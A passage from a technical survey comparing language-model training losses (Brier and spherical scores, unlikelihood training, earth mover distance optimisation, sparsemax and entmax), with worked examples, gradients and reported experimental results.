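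The Brier and spherical scores are not local, meaning they depend on how the model spreads probability over the tokens that did not occur. If a model gives the observed token a probability of 0.6, its log loss is 0.51 wherever the other 0.4 goes. Its Brier score (higher is better) is 0.76 if two other tokens share the remainder equally and 0.68 if a single token has all of it. The spherical score falls from 0.90 to 0.83. Both scores therefore penalise one confident wrong guess more than several weak ones with the same total probability.

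The average Brier score over real data is 2Σpq − Σq², which rearranges to

Σp² − Σ(p − q)².

The average Brier score, written so that higher is better, is Σp² − Σ(p − q)², where p is the true next-token distribution and q is the model's. The model cannot affect the first term, and the second is zero only when q = p, so the score is strictly proper. The average spherical score is Σpq/|q|, which equals |p| times the cosine of the angle between p and q. It is highest when q points in the same direction as p, which for probability distributions means q = p. For p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), a model with q = p averages 0.46 on the Brier score and 0.68 on the spherical score, while a model that puts all its probability on the top token averages 0.20 and 0.60.

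That second model would win under expected accuracy, the loss at the extreme end of GOLD, MixCE and TaiLr. Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, relates the two by an identity:

qᵢ = ½ · (Brier score) + ½ · Σⱼ qⱼ².

The last sum is the probability that two independent draws from the model give the same token. It grows whenever probability concentrates on one token, right or wrong, and it is the part of expected accuracy that causes the collapse. The Brier score subtracts this part. Fan proves that the coefficient of this sum must be exact. In the worked example, halving the Σq² term in the Brier score moves the optimum to (0.8, 0.2, 0), and doubling it gives the flatter (0.47, 0.32, 0.22).

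Two families generalise these scores, each with an exponent α above 1. The α-power score is

α qᵢ^(α−1) − (α − 1) Σⱼ qⱼ^α,

which is the Brier score at α = 2. After subtracting 1 and dividing by α − 1, it approaches log qᵢ as α approaches 1, so the family connects the Brier score to MLE. Its propriety follows from the fact that the curve x^α lies above its tangents. For each token, p^α ≥ q^α + α q^(α−1)(p − q), with equality only at p = q. Adding these inequalities over all tokens shows that the average score never exceeds Σp^α, and the model reaches that value only at q = p.

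The pseudo-spherical score is

qᵢ^(α−1) / (Σⱼ qⱼ^α)^((α−1)/α),

which is the spherical score at α = 2. Hölder's inequality, a general form of the cosine argument above, shows that its average is highest only at q = p.

### From whole texts to single tokens

Applying these scores to whole texts would require computing Σq² over every possible text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ texts of just 20 tokens. Estimating the sum by checking whether two sampled texts match does not help much, because long texts drawn from a language model almost never match, so the estimate would nearly always be zero.

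Even the exact Brier score over whole texts would be of little use for training. Every long text has a tiny probability under both the data distribution and any model that produces varied text, so the squared differences between these probabilities are tiny whether the model is good or bad. The α-power score is related to the density power divergence used in statistics. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) warns that this divergence gives less weight to observations that are improbable under the model. With high-dimensional data, a careless choice of the exponent can make the analysis disregard most of the observations.

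Shao and colleagues instead score each next-token prediction separately and add up the results:

loss(x) = −Σₜ S(q(· | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), xₜ),

where S is the chosen score. If S is strictly proper, the average loss is lowest only when the model's next-token distribution matches p after every real prefix.

The log score of a whole text is the sum of the log scores of its tokens. The Brier and spherical scores don't add up this way, so summing them over tokens gives a different loss from scoring the whole text, though the optimum is the same. As in MixCE, all the prefixes come from human text.

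### How the scores price errors

Each strictly proper score measures the gap between p and q as the average score lost by predicting q instead of p. This gap is forward KL for the log score and the squared distance Σ(p − q)² for the Brier score. Both are zero only when q = p, but they can rank other predictions very differently.

Forward KL is the sum over the vocabulary of one non-negative term per token, p log(p/q) − p + q, because the added −p + q sums to zero. This lets us compare the penalties for single errors. The first two rows below show one token's contribution, and the others use the full three-token example.

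| Error | Forward KL | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 for a token of true probability 0.01 | 0.0140 | 0.000081 |
| 0.5 for a token of true probability 0.6 | 0.0094 | 0.0100 |
| 0.10 on a single impossible token | 0.105 | 0.0146 |
| 0.10 spread over thousands of impossible tokens | 0.105 | 0.0046 |
| The third real token is missing | infinite | 0.0156 |

Under KL, underestimating the rare token tenfold adds about 1.5 times as much loss as the error on the common token, but under the Brier score it adds only about 1/120 as much. *Tracking Changing Probabilities via Dynamic Learners* (2024) raises the same objection to the Brier score in another setting. The score is easier to work with because it is bounded, but it barely distinguishes a one-in-twenty event from an impossible one. This is a serious weakness for language, where probabilities span orders of magnitude.

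The table also suggests which faults of sampled text a Brier loss might fix. A Brier loss penalizes one prominent impossible token and a missing real token about equally, whereas forward KL penalizes the missing token infinitely more. But the Brier penalty for junk spread thinly over the vocabulary is less than a third of the penalty for junk on one token. Unbiased sampling draws from this thin tail, which is one of the main suspected causes of incoherent text, and a Brier loss puts little pressure on the model to shrink it.

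The scores also weight prefixes differently. A model that starts from a uniform guess over 32,000 tokens and learns the correct distribution lowers its log loss by 9.5 on the worked example and by 3.5 on an open-ended prefix with 1,000 equally likely continuations. Its Brier score rises by 0.46 and 0.001, respectively. The improvement on the more predictable prefix is therefore 2.7 times as large under MLE, about 475 times as large under the Brier score, and about 26 times as large under the spherical score. A network with limited capacity will tend to use it where the loss can fall furthest, which under the Brier score means positions with only a few plausible continuations.

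### Gradients

The price of errors describes where training should end up, but the gradient determines how fast it gets there. For the Brier loss, the gradient on the logit of the observed token is

−2q(1 − 2q + Σⱼ qⱼ²),

where q is the probability of that token. For MLE it is −(1 − q), and for the spherical loss it is −(q/|q|)(1 − q²/Σⱼ qⱼ²). The table gives the sizes of these gradients, that is, how strongly one example pulls up the observed token.

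| Model's prediction | MLE | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over 32,000 tokens | 1.00 | 0.00006 | 0.006 |
| 0.001 on the observed token, 0.95 on a wrong one | 1.00 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), first token observed | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

When a model starts with uniform predictions, the gradient that raises the correct token's logit is about 16,000 times smaller under the Brier loss than under MLE. A uniformly small gradient would do little harm with Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, because Adam divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients. However, the gradient is roughly proportional to the correct token's current probability, so the model learns common tokens before rare ones.

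The second row matters for fine-tuning because both bounded losses barely correct a model that is confidently wrong. As with the weight q, this helps against errors in the data but makes the model slower to learn new facts.

MLE and the Brier loss also treat wrong tokens differently. Suppose the model predicts (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the third token occurs. MLE pushes the other two logits down by 0.6 and 0.3, in proportion to their probabilities. The Brier loss pushes down only the more probable wrong token, by 0.29, and slightly raises the other, by 0.04.

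The softmax is part of the reason squared error is hard to optimise. Hui and Belkin (2020), in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*, compared the squared loss with cross-entropy on 28 classification tasks and found that the squared loss was at least as accurate on 22. They raised the learning rate, rescaled the loss for tasks with 42 or more classes, and removed the softmax because it impeded optimisation. The tasks closest to language modelling were predicting the characters or subwords of two text collections, text8 and enwik8. The squared loss was slightly more accurate on text8 (73.2% against 72.8%) and less accurate on enwik8 (76.7% against 77.5%). These results show that squared error can train large networks well, but a language model needs the softmax, or a substitute, to produce probabilities to sample from.

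### Worse from scratch, better in fine-tuning

Shao and colleagues first trained transformers from scratch on English–German translation, English–French translation and news summarisation. On all three tasks, the log score learned fastest and gave the best result, followed by the spherical score and then the Brier score. This ranking matches the size of their gradients when the model's predictions start out uniform, and Shao and colleagues also suspect that the log score did better because of its larger early gradients. They add that all their settings came from earlier work that had tuned them for the log score, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the other two.

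They then used the new losses only for the last part of training. On English–German, for example, they trained with MLE first and switched losses for the final 50,000 of 200,000 steps, keeping the total amount of training the same. They also fine-tuned LLaMA models on 52,000 instruction examples, as in the convex-composition experiments, changing only the loss.

| Task | MLE | Brier | Spherical |
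|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, English–German (BLEU) | 27.6 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| Transformer, English–French (BLEU) | 41.9 | 42.5 | 42.1 |
| Transformer, news summaries (ROUGE-L) | 36.4 | 36.8 | 36.7 |
| LLaMA-7B, translation (average BLEU) | 17.6 | 20.9 | 21.0 |
| LLaMA-13B, translation (average BLEU) | 20.7 | 22.4 | 22.1 |
| LLaMA-7B, news summaries (ROUGE-L) | 26.4 | 29.7 | 28.5 |

The gains for the small transformers are modest, and reruns of MixCE, TaiLr and convex-composition learning in the same paper improved translation by up to 0.34 BLEU. LLaMA-7B gained much more, which brought its translations to about the level of the 13-billion-parameter model trained with MLE. It also gained more than it did with convex-composition learning on the same baseline. A loss that keeps p as its target did better than one that deliberately sharpens it, which suggests that the sharper target was not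 the main source of the earlier gains. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the Brier loss added 3.7 points from Chinese to English but only 0.2 from English to German.

All of these outputs came from beam search that kept two to five partial texts at a time. Beam search uses only the top of the distribution, which is where the Brier loss concentrates learning, so we can infer little from these results about text sampled from the whole distribution.

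The paper's only test with open-ended questions was MT-bench, a set of two-turn questions in eight categories. The models fine-tuned with the Brier and spherical scores did better overall, especially at extracting information and reasoning, while the model trained with the log score was still better at writing, roleplay and questions on science and technology. Each category has only ten questions, so the differences between categories are weak evidence. Still, the pattern is what you would expect from how the scores penalize errors, since extraction has few correct continuations at each step and creative writing has many.

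Shao and colleagues conjecture that the losses complement each other, because switching to a different route towards the same optimum can free a stuck model. Their measurements suggest that the effect is at least partly a trade-off. During fine-tuning with the Brier or spherical loss, both of those scores and BLEU improved on the English–German test set, but the log score dropped sharply. A model that had escaped a poor solution should have improved on the log score too. The fine-tuned models apparently predicted common tokens better and rare ones worse, which would make unusual but valid wording less likely in sampled text.

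Shao and colleagues also varied α between 1.5 and 2.5 for both families. Results were best and most stable at α = 2. Performance usually fell noticeably at larger values and stayed competitive at smaller ones. For the α-power loss, the pull on the observed token at a uniform start is 0.004 at α = 1.5, 0.00006 at α = 2 and less than 0.000001 at α = 2.5, so larger exponents give unlikely tokens an even weaker signal.

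The advantage in late training also appears outside autoregressive models. Jiang, Zang and Yu (2026), in *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision*, studied a model that generates a whole passage by gradually removing noise from token vectors. Using the same amount of data each time, they continued training from a pretrained checkpoint with three different losses: a Brier loss on token identities, cross-entropy, and squared error on the vectors. The Brier version's generated text had the lowest perplexity on two corpora, with means of 34.9 and 80.1, although repetitive text also has low perplexity.

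### Score smoothing

Translation models often use label smoothing, which discourages overconfidence by moving a small share ε of the target probability from p to a uniform distribution. With V tokens, the target becomes (1 − ε)p + ε/V. Shao and colleagues extend this to any score by replacing S(q, i) with

(1 − ε) S(q, i) + (ε/V) Σⱼ S(q, j).

The average of this smoothed score equals the average of the original score on smoothed data, so the only optimum is the smoothed target.

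In practice, the Brier and spherical scores barely penalize a model for ignoring label smoothing. Suppose the vocabulary size V is 100, the next token is certain and the smoothing weight ε is 0.1. The smoothed target gives the correct token a probability of 0.901 and each of the others 0.001. A model that predicts the correct token with certainty has an average log score of minus infinity, compared with −0.778 at the target. Its Brier score is 0.802 instead of 0.812, and its spherical score is 0.9010 instead of 0.9011. Adding (ε/V) log qⱼ to either score for every token j whose probability qⱼ is below ε/V fixes this without changing the optimum, because no token is below ε/V at the target.

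Shao and colleagues tested this on translation into English from ten languages, with about 200,000 sentence pairs each. An MLE baseline with label smoothing averaged 33.91 BLEU. Fine-tuning it with the Brier score gave 33.63 without smoothing, 33.80 with the smoothed score and 34.49 with the added log term. The spherical score followed the same pattern, reaching 34.43 with the log term. The best version uses the Brier score for most of the distribution and the log score for tokens with almost no probability, where the Brier score is weakest.

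### Tests on sampled, open-ended text

In *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*, Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide the missing comparison under unbiased sampling. They trained OPT-125M, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo-1.3B on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, with several losses and the same training settings for each loss. They used MAUVE to score 80-token continuations of short prompts from four datasets.

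Their main proposal changes the input rather than the loss. Before each prediction, in both training and generation, it inserts synonyms of a few randomly chosen words at random places in the prefix. This is meant to make the model more reliable on prefixes unlike those in its training data. They combined this perturbation with MLE and with the Brier loss. The table shows MAUVE averaged over the three models.

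| Prompts from | MLE | Brier | MLE, perturbed | Brier, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| WikiText-103 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| WebText | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| WritingPrompts | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

On unaltered input, the Brier loss did worse than MLE in eight of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, tied in two and did better in two. Standard errors were as large as 0.05, so many of the differences could be noise, but there is no sign of the gains seen with beam search. This fits the earlier calculation that a Brier loss only weakly penalizes small probabilities spread over many bad tokens, which harm sampled text but hardly affect beam search.

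With perturbed input the order reversed, and the Brier loss beat MLE in eleven of the twelve combinations. The largest gap was on WebText with GPT-2, at 0.67 against 0.57. It is unclear why the Brier loss gains more from perturbation. Perturbing the input only during training or only during generation did not give the same benefit, so the result depends on perturbing both stages as well as on the loss. Cen and colleagues also used only one decoding method, so it is unknown whether MLE with a tuned top-p would have matched either version.

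### Brier scores as measures and rewards

The sum Σq² is the probability that two samples from the model match, so the Brier score can be estimated from samples alone. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses such an estimate because its model predicts a single vector that stands for several tokens. The model can sample these vectors but does not provide their probabilities, so its perplexity cannot be computed. The estimator draws two continuations from the model, adds 1 for each that matches the real one and subtracts 1 if the two match each other. Its expected value is 2q − Σq², where q is the probability of the real continuation.

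Their measure, BrierLM, applies the estimator to sequences of one to four tokens, treating each sequence as a single outcome, and multiplies the geometric mean of the four scores by 100. Across checkpoints of ordinary autoregressive models, all trained with MLE, BrierLM and cross-entropy had a correlation of −0.966, so they rank such models almost identically. When models are trained with the Brier loss instead, the Brier and log scores can move in opposite directions, as in the translation experiment above, so BrierLM cannot replace perplexity for comparing training losses.

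Fan uses the same property in reinforcement learning. A common method, GRPO, samples several answers to a problem and reinforces those that beat the group's average reward. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, GRPO essentially maximizes expected accuracy. Fan trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way on mathematics. The model's chance of answering correctly in a single attempt at temperature 1 rose from 38.8% to 51.4%, but its chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts at temperature 0.6 stayed at 83.6%. The model had mainly concentrated on answers it already gave most often.

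The proposed remedy subtracts from each answer's reward the share of the other samples that gave the same answer, which turns the objective into the Brier score. If a model cannot distinguish two kinds of problem, and answer A is correct for 70% of the problems and B for 30%, the plain reward trains it to always answer A. The Brier reward trains it to answer A 70% of the time, so B remains available if the model later learns to tell the problems apart. In a simulation, this raised the chance of a correct answer among 16 samples from 86.6% to 97.8%. Fan has tested the method only in simulations. The method adds the sharpening back in the last fifth of training to recover accuracy on single attempts.

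Using different proper scores as rewards also produces different models. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B to state the probability of news events, such as whether two governments would sign a ceasefire by a given date. They ran the same training with five strictly proper scores as the reward and tested each version on 965 questions.

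Four of the five rewards gave similar results. The Brier reward gave the lowest average squared error, 0.1648 against 0.1653 for the log reward and 0.1861 for the untrained model. It was also the best at ranking likely events above unlikely ones. The log reward gave the best log score and the best calibration, meaning its stated probabilities were closest to the observed frequencies. The fifth reward responds mainly to differences near a probability of 0.5. Its calibration error was more than twice that of the log reward, and its responses averaged about 2,700 tokens, against 454.

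Turtel and colleagues ran each condition once, then repeated the log and Brier conditions with three random seeds. The small differences in overall accuracy changed with the seed, but the two models consistently made different kinds of error. The Brier-trained model's forecasts carried more information about the outcome, while the log-trained model's forecasts varied less from one attempt to the next. Each forecast is a number that the model writes at the end of its reasoning, so the experiment does not show how either score affects the variety of the text itself.

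## Losses that treat wrong tokens unequally or set them to zero

Suppose the next word in a training text is "glad", and the model gave 0.6 to "glad", 0.3 to "happy" and 0.1 to "galaxy". Cross-entropy lowers the logit of each wrong token in proportion to that token's probability, so this step pushes "happy" down three times as hard as "galaxy". With unlimited data, these pushes balance when the model's probabilities match the true ones. But if a prefix occurs only once, only similar prefixes elsewhere in the data can correct the pushes made after it.

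The Brier loss redistributes the downward pushes on wrong tokens using the model's own probabilities. Unlikelihood training and EMO use outside information about the wrong tokens, such as whether a word has already appeared or how close its meaning is to that of the observed word. Sparsemax and related functions replace the softmax and can give a wrong token a probability of exactly zero.

### Unlikelihood training

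Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, kept cross-entropy and added a penalty on tokens that the model should avoid, which they call negative candidates. At each position the candidates are all the tokens that have already appeared in the text, except the one that actually comes next. If x is the observed token, C the set of candidates and u the strength of the penalty, the loss is

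−log q(x) − u · Σ log(1 − q(c)), summed over the candidates c in C.

The penalty is near zero when a candidate is improbable and grows without limit as its probability approaches 1. With one candidate, the downward push on its logit is (1 + u) · q(c), compared with q(c) under cross-entropy alone. The other wrong tokens are pushed down less than under cross-entropy alone. If u = 1 and the candidate has more than half of the probability, their logits rise.

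The new term changes what the model learns. If only the first token of the shared example has already appeared in the text, the loss penalises it in the 40% of cases where it is not the next token. Minimising the average loss then divides the odds of that token by 1 + u. With u = 1, the odds fall from 1.5 to 0.75, and the optimum is (0.43, 0.43, 0.14) instead of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). If all three tokens have already appeared, the penalties balance and the optimum is p again. The loss therefore moves probability from old words to new ones, even when the old words ought to recur.

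Words often recur in ordinary prose. In the Wikipedia text that Welleck and colleagues used, 49% of tokens had already occurred within the previous 128 words. Their MLE model's most likely next token had occurred there 62% of the time, so the model did repeat too much, but a penalty on every earlier word does not distinguish excessive repetition from ordinary repetition.

Like MixCE and TaiLr, the token-level loss also has the weakness that all its prefixes come from human text, where loops hardly ever occur. A second, sequence-level version trains on the model's own output. The model is given 50 tokens of real text and generates 100 more by greedy decoding. If a generated token belongs to a phrase that has already occurred, it is the only negative candidate at its position, and the loss there is −log(1 − q) for that token. Decoding is slow, so Welleck and colleagues used this version only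 in a final stage of 1,500 updates. About half of those updates used generated text, and the rest used the original loss.

### Repetition before and after

They trained a 16-layer transformer on WikiText-103 and had it continue 50-token openings. For continuations generated by beam search with a beam width of 10, the table gives the share of repeated four-token phrases (seq-rep-4) and the number of different words across all the continuations. It also gives the perplexity on held-out text.

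| Training | Repeated phrases | Different words | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE | 0.523 | 9,500 | 25.64 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 0.336 | 11,700 | 26.91 |
| MLE, then sequence-level | 0.019 | 18,300 | 25.42 |
| Token-level, then sequence-level | 0.013 | 19,100 | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.006 | 19,800 | – |

The model in the third row had practically the same perplexity as the MLE baseline but repeated almost nothing, which confirms that perplexity does not reveal loops. The sequence-level stage produced most of the improvement. It also cut the rate of repeated phrases in a pretrained GPT-2 from 0.506 to 0.042. With both stages, the rate under greedy decoding fell from 0.442 to 0.058, a smaller improvement than under beam search.

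Welleck and colleagues take this as evidence that the likelihood objective is a primary cause of degeneration. That inference is less well supported than the result, because their penalty explicitly targets repeated phrases and would reduce repetition whether the cause lay in the loss, the data or the network.

Crowdworkers then chose the more natural of two continuations. They preferred the model with both stages over MLE in 82% of comparisons when both models used beam search, the decoding method that suits MLE worst. They preferred it in 59% of comparisons against MLE with top-p sampling at 0.9 and in 60% against MLE with a decoding rule that forbids repeated four-token phrases, but neither difference was statistically significant. A smaller group of language-technology researchers preferred the unlikelihood model more clearly, in 83% and 74% of these comparisons, respectively.

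Other researchers got less favourable results with the unlikelihood loss. In *Sparse Text Generation*, Martins, Marinho and Martins (2020) used it to fine-tune GPT-2 Medium, though they had to halve the context to 256 tokens to fit it in memory. The unlikelihood model's next-token scores are close to those of greedy decoding, so they probably decoded it deterministically. Across 1,000 story continuations, it used 5,509 different words, compared with 1,750 for greedy MLE, 12,008 for MLE with top-p and 15,377 for human writers. Judges rated its stories 3.3 out of 5 for fluency and 3.0 for coherence, slightly below top-p at 3.5 and 3.1.

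Unlikelihood training thus fixes repetition and makes beam search usable for open-ended text. It does not fix incoherence, because a nonsense token that has not appeared before is never a candidate for the penalty. In the calculation above, every token outside the candidate set gained 43%, so nonsense tokens would gain as much as good ones.

### Earth mover distance

EMO (earth mover distance optimisation) uses similarity of meaning instead of recent occurrence. The earth mover distance measures the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another. It treats probability as a pile of earth and gives each pair of tokens a cost C(i, j) for moving one unit from i to j. A plan γ(i, j) specifies how much moves between each pair, and the distance is

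the minimum over all plans of Σ γ(i, j) C(i, j),

where the amounts leaving the tokens must add up to q and the amounts arriving must add up to p.

Ren and colleagues set the cost to 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two tokens' vectors in the final layer of a model already trained with MLE, and keep it fixed during training. Words that appear in the same contexts, such as "glad" and "happy", have a low cost. Suppose the cost is 0.2 between "glad" and "happy", and 1 between "galaxy" and either of them. If a model wrongly moves 0.1 of its probability from "glad" to "happy", its earth mover distance from the true distribution is 0.02. If it moves that probability to "galaxy" instead, the distance is 0.1. Total variation distance is 0.1 in both cases. The two distances would be equal if the cost were 1 between every pair of different tokens.

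Finding the best plan takes time proportional to roughly the cube of the vocabulary size, and an external solver would block the gradient. Ren and colleagues therefore use a plan that is always allowed but rarely the best one, γ(i, j) = qᵢ pⱼ, which spreads the probability of every token over all the others in the proportions of p. This gives the upper bound

Σ qᵢ pⱼ C(i, j).

With an observed token x in place of p, the bound becomes Σ qᵢ C(i, x), the average cost between a token drawn from the model and the real one. The gradient for each logit is the token's probability times the difference between its cost and this average (its cost minus the average). In the opening example the average cost is 0.16, so the bound lowers the logit of "galaxy" by 0.084 and that of "happy" by 0.012, whereas cross-entropy lowers them by 0.1 and 0.3.

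The bound has the same defect as the one behind TaiLr. Averaged over real text, it is linear in q, so its minimum puts all the probability on the token with the lowest expected cost. Ren and colleagues point this out for a target distribution that spreads over several tokens. They train on single observed tokens, but averaging over the data restores the spread. If p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for "glad", "happy" and "galaxy", the expected costs are 0.16, 0.22 and 0.90, and the optimum is q = (1, 0, 0). The bound is even lower for this collapsed model (0.16) than for a perfect one (0.25), although the perfect model's true distance is zero.

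The chosen token need not be the most common one. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, and the low penalty is now for confusing the last two, the second is chosen, because it incurs only that low penalty when its near-synonym is correct. MixCE and TaiLr cannot reorder tokens in this way.

Ren and colleagues also derive a version for cases where p is known. It sums the absolute differences between q and p, weighted by expected cost, and reaches zero when q = p. But for human text, p is unknown.

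### EMO's final loss

The gradient of the bound is small for a weak model, so the final loss adds cross-entropy back:

½ · [−log q(x) + R · Σ qᵢ C(i, x)].

R is the current ratio of the first term to the second, treated as a fixed number, so the two parts always have equal size. In the opening example, the combined loss lowers "happy" by 0.17 and "galaxy" by 0.18.

Cross-entropy prevents the collapse. At the optimum each token's probability is

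qᵢ = pᵢ / (1 + R · (cᵢ − c̄)),

where cᵢ is the expected cost of token i and c̄ is the average cost under the model. Tokens that are close to the usual continuations gain, and distant ones lose. With the costs above, the optimum is about (0.72, 0.26, 0.02) if R comes from average losses, and about (0.68, 0.30, 0.02) if each training token has its own R. MixCE at η = 0.5 gives (0.68, 0.25, 0.07). EMO is thus another sharpener, but it mostly spares synonyms and takes its probability from the odd one out. That is useful if the odd one out is a scraping error and harmful if it is an unexpected but apt word.

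### EMO against MLE

Ren and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and OPT-125M, a small Meta model, for three epochs on each of six datasets, then generated continuations by unbiased sampling. The table gives MAUVE scores multiplied by 100 and averaged over three training runs.

| Dataset | GPT-2, MLE | GPT-2, EMO | OPT, MLE | OPT, EMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 77.5 | 87.5 | 77.2 | 82.9 |
| WikiText-103 | 77.1 | 82.1 | 75.8 | 81.0 |
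| WebText | 75.5 | 80.5 | 74.7 | 80.7 |
| Penn Treebank (financial news) | 76.1 | 79.6 | 83.6 | 86.1 |
| WritingPrompts | 83.6 | 87.4 | 84.1 | 87.9 |
| AG News | 75.0 | 84.9 | 82.1 | 84.8 |

EMO won all twelve comparisons, by an average of 6.2 points with GPT-2 and 4.3 with OPT. In the same tests, MixCE and TaiLr scored within 2.3 points of MLE.

To see where the gain came from, they also fine-tuned GPT-2 on text generated by GPT-2 Large, whose probabilities they knew. Samples from the MLE model had a perplexity of 114.5 under GPT-2 Large, and samples from the EMO model 55.9. On held-out text from GPT-2 Large, the MLE model had the lower perplexity, 70.1 against 74.9 for EMO. A model can't predict GPT-2 Large's text better than GPT-2 Large itself does, so GPT-2 Large's perplexity on its own samples should be about 70 or less. The MLE samples were therefore clearly too improbable. The comparison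 doesn't include GPT-2 Large's actual perplexity on its own samples, so we can't tell whether the EMO samples were about right or too probable.

Ren and colleagues attribute EMO's higher held-out perplexity to the way it accounts for plausible alternatives to the observed token. The optimum above suggests a simpler explanation, since any sharpened model has a higher loss on unusual words.

EMO also improved instruction tuning. On 805 instructions, GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. LLaMA-7B won 59.3% of these comparisons after MLE training and 68.4% after EMO. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 won 67.3% and 79.1%. Average answer length barely differed (233 tokens for MLE, 226 for EMO), so GPT-4's known preference for long answers does not explain the gap. EMO raised the smaller LLaMA 2's win rate by only 2.6 and 4.1 points when the model was trained on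 two other instruction datasets.

Ren and colleagues also trained LLaMA-7B on WikiText-103 and tested it on classification and multiple-choice tasks. Accuracy at recognising emotions in tweets rose from 53.5% with MLE to 65.6% with their loss, and accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam, rose from 31.9% to 34.8%. The model does these tasks by scoring each candidate answer, so the results are weak evidence about the text it writes.

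EMO therefore makes unbiased samples more coherent, as measured by MAUVE. Ren and colleagues did not measure repetition, and no term in the loss targets it. A sharper distribution would, if anything, make loops slightly more likely. Ren and colleagues also used only unbiased sampling on open-ended text, so it is unclear whether MLE with a well-chosen top-p would have closed the gap.

### Replacing the softmax

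*From Softmax to Sparsemax* (Martins and Astudillo, 2016) replaced the softmax with sparsemax, a function that can output exact zeros. Sparsemax returns the probability distribution closest to the logits in squared distance. It subtracts a threshold τ from every logit and sets negative results to zero, with τ chosen so that the remaining values add up to 1.

Take four tokens with logits 1.0, 0.7, 0.5 and −1.0. The algorithm sorts them and finds the largest k for which 1 + k times the k-th logit exceeds the sum of the top k. For k = 3 the test is 2.5 > 2.2, which holds, and for k = 4 it is −3 > 1.2, which fails. So three tokens survive, and τ = (2.2 − 1)/3 = 0.4. Subtracting 0.4 gives the shared example exactly, plus a zero:

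| Logit | Softmax | Entmax (1.5) | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| −1.0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

Entmax, which Peters and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a family of functions with a parameter α that includes softmax (α = 1) and sparsemax (α = 2). For values in between, a token with logit z gets probability [(α − 1)z − τ]^(1/(α − 1)), where τ is a threshold and a negative bracket is set to zero. At α = 1.5, the probability is (z/2 − τ)², or zero if z/2 is below τ.

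The ordinary log loss is useless here, since a single observed token with probability zero would make it infinite. Martins and Astudillo instead built a loss whose gradient has the same form as that of cross-entropy: q − 1 for the observed token and q for every other. For an observed token k it is

−zₖ + ½ Σ (zⱼ² − τ²) + ½, summed over the surviving tokens j.

In the example, the loss is 0.13 if the first token occurs and 2.13 if the token with zero probability occurs. Entmax has a loss with the same gradient. Averaged over real text, the gradient after a prefix is q − p, which is zero only when q = p. Unlike top-p sampling, these losses therefore give every token its true probability at the population optimum, so only tokens that never follow the prefix get zero.

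When the observed token's score is above the threshold, the sparsemax loss equals half the squared distance between q and the observed outcome, so it agrees with the Brier score. But their gradients can differ greatly. When training starts from a uniform distribution over 32,000 tokens, the Brier loss on a softmax gives the observed token's score a gradient near zero, while the sparsemax loss gives it a gradient of magnitude almost 1, as cross-entropy does. The sparsemax gradient also has magnitude 1 when the observed token's probability has fallen to zero.

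Sparsemax and entmax losses give no gradient to wrong tokens whose probability is already zero. Pu, Lian and Chen (2026), in *Is Softmax Loss all you need?*, prove that both still rank the top classes correctly at their optimum. But low-scoring tokens all get a probability of zero whatever their logits, so the outputs don't distinguish between them. The loss surface also contains large flat regions, which Pu and colleagues argue hinder training. Their experiments are on recommendation systems with many items, not language.

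A third property is a margin. The sparsemax loss reaches exactly zero once the observed token's logit leads every other by 1, and the entmax loss with α = 1.5 does so once it leads by 2. Beyond that margin the example contributes no gradient to the logits, whereas cross-entropy keeps falling as the observed token becomes more probable.

### Early results on sparse text

Martins, Marinho and Martins were the first to use entmax for open-ended text generation. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium with the entmax loss, using α of 1.2 or 1.3, and sampled directly from the sparse output. On WikiText-103 the model kept a median of 1,210 of its 50,257 tokens, compared with 210 for top-p sampling at 0.95. The number varied more with the context than it did under top-p sampling, ranging from 1 to more than 28,000.

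Entmax had very little effect on next-token repetition. On WikiText-103, the measure of how often a predicted token repeated a recent one was 0.346 for entmax, 0.349 for plain softmax sampling and 0.357 for top-p. The difference was larger in the stories, where entmax produced 14,702 different words across the 1,000 openings, close to the 15,377 in the human stories.

Five judges each scored continuations of 100 stories out of 5. Entmax and top-p tied on fluency at 3.5, but entmax scored slightly higher on coherence (3.2 against 3.1) and clearly higher on engagement (3.6 against 3.2). When 12 volunteers held conversations with the models, entmax again scored higher on engagement (3.9 against 3.3) and slightly higher on staying in character. Neither evaluation included plain softmax sampling. For the dialogue models, Martins and colleagues tuned top-p on a next-token score rather than on conversation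 quality, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

Entmax could plausibly remedy incoherence, because it removes the unreliable tail during training. Like MixCE, it does not fix loops under greedy decoding, because the most likely token stays the most likely.

Speed was the main practical obstacle to using entmax. The original algorithm sorts the logits, and *Speeding Up Entmax* (2021) describes it as significantly slower than softmax for vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens. The paper proposes an alternative that keeps the sparse output and runs as fast as softmax. Researchers have also used entmax outside the output layer. For example, *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) applies it to attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier tokens a transformer draws on.

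### Losses from f-divergences

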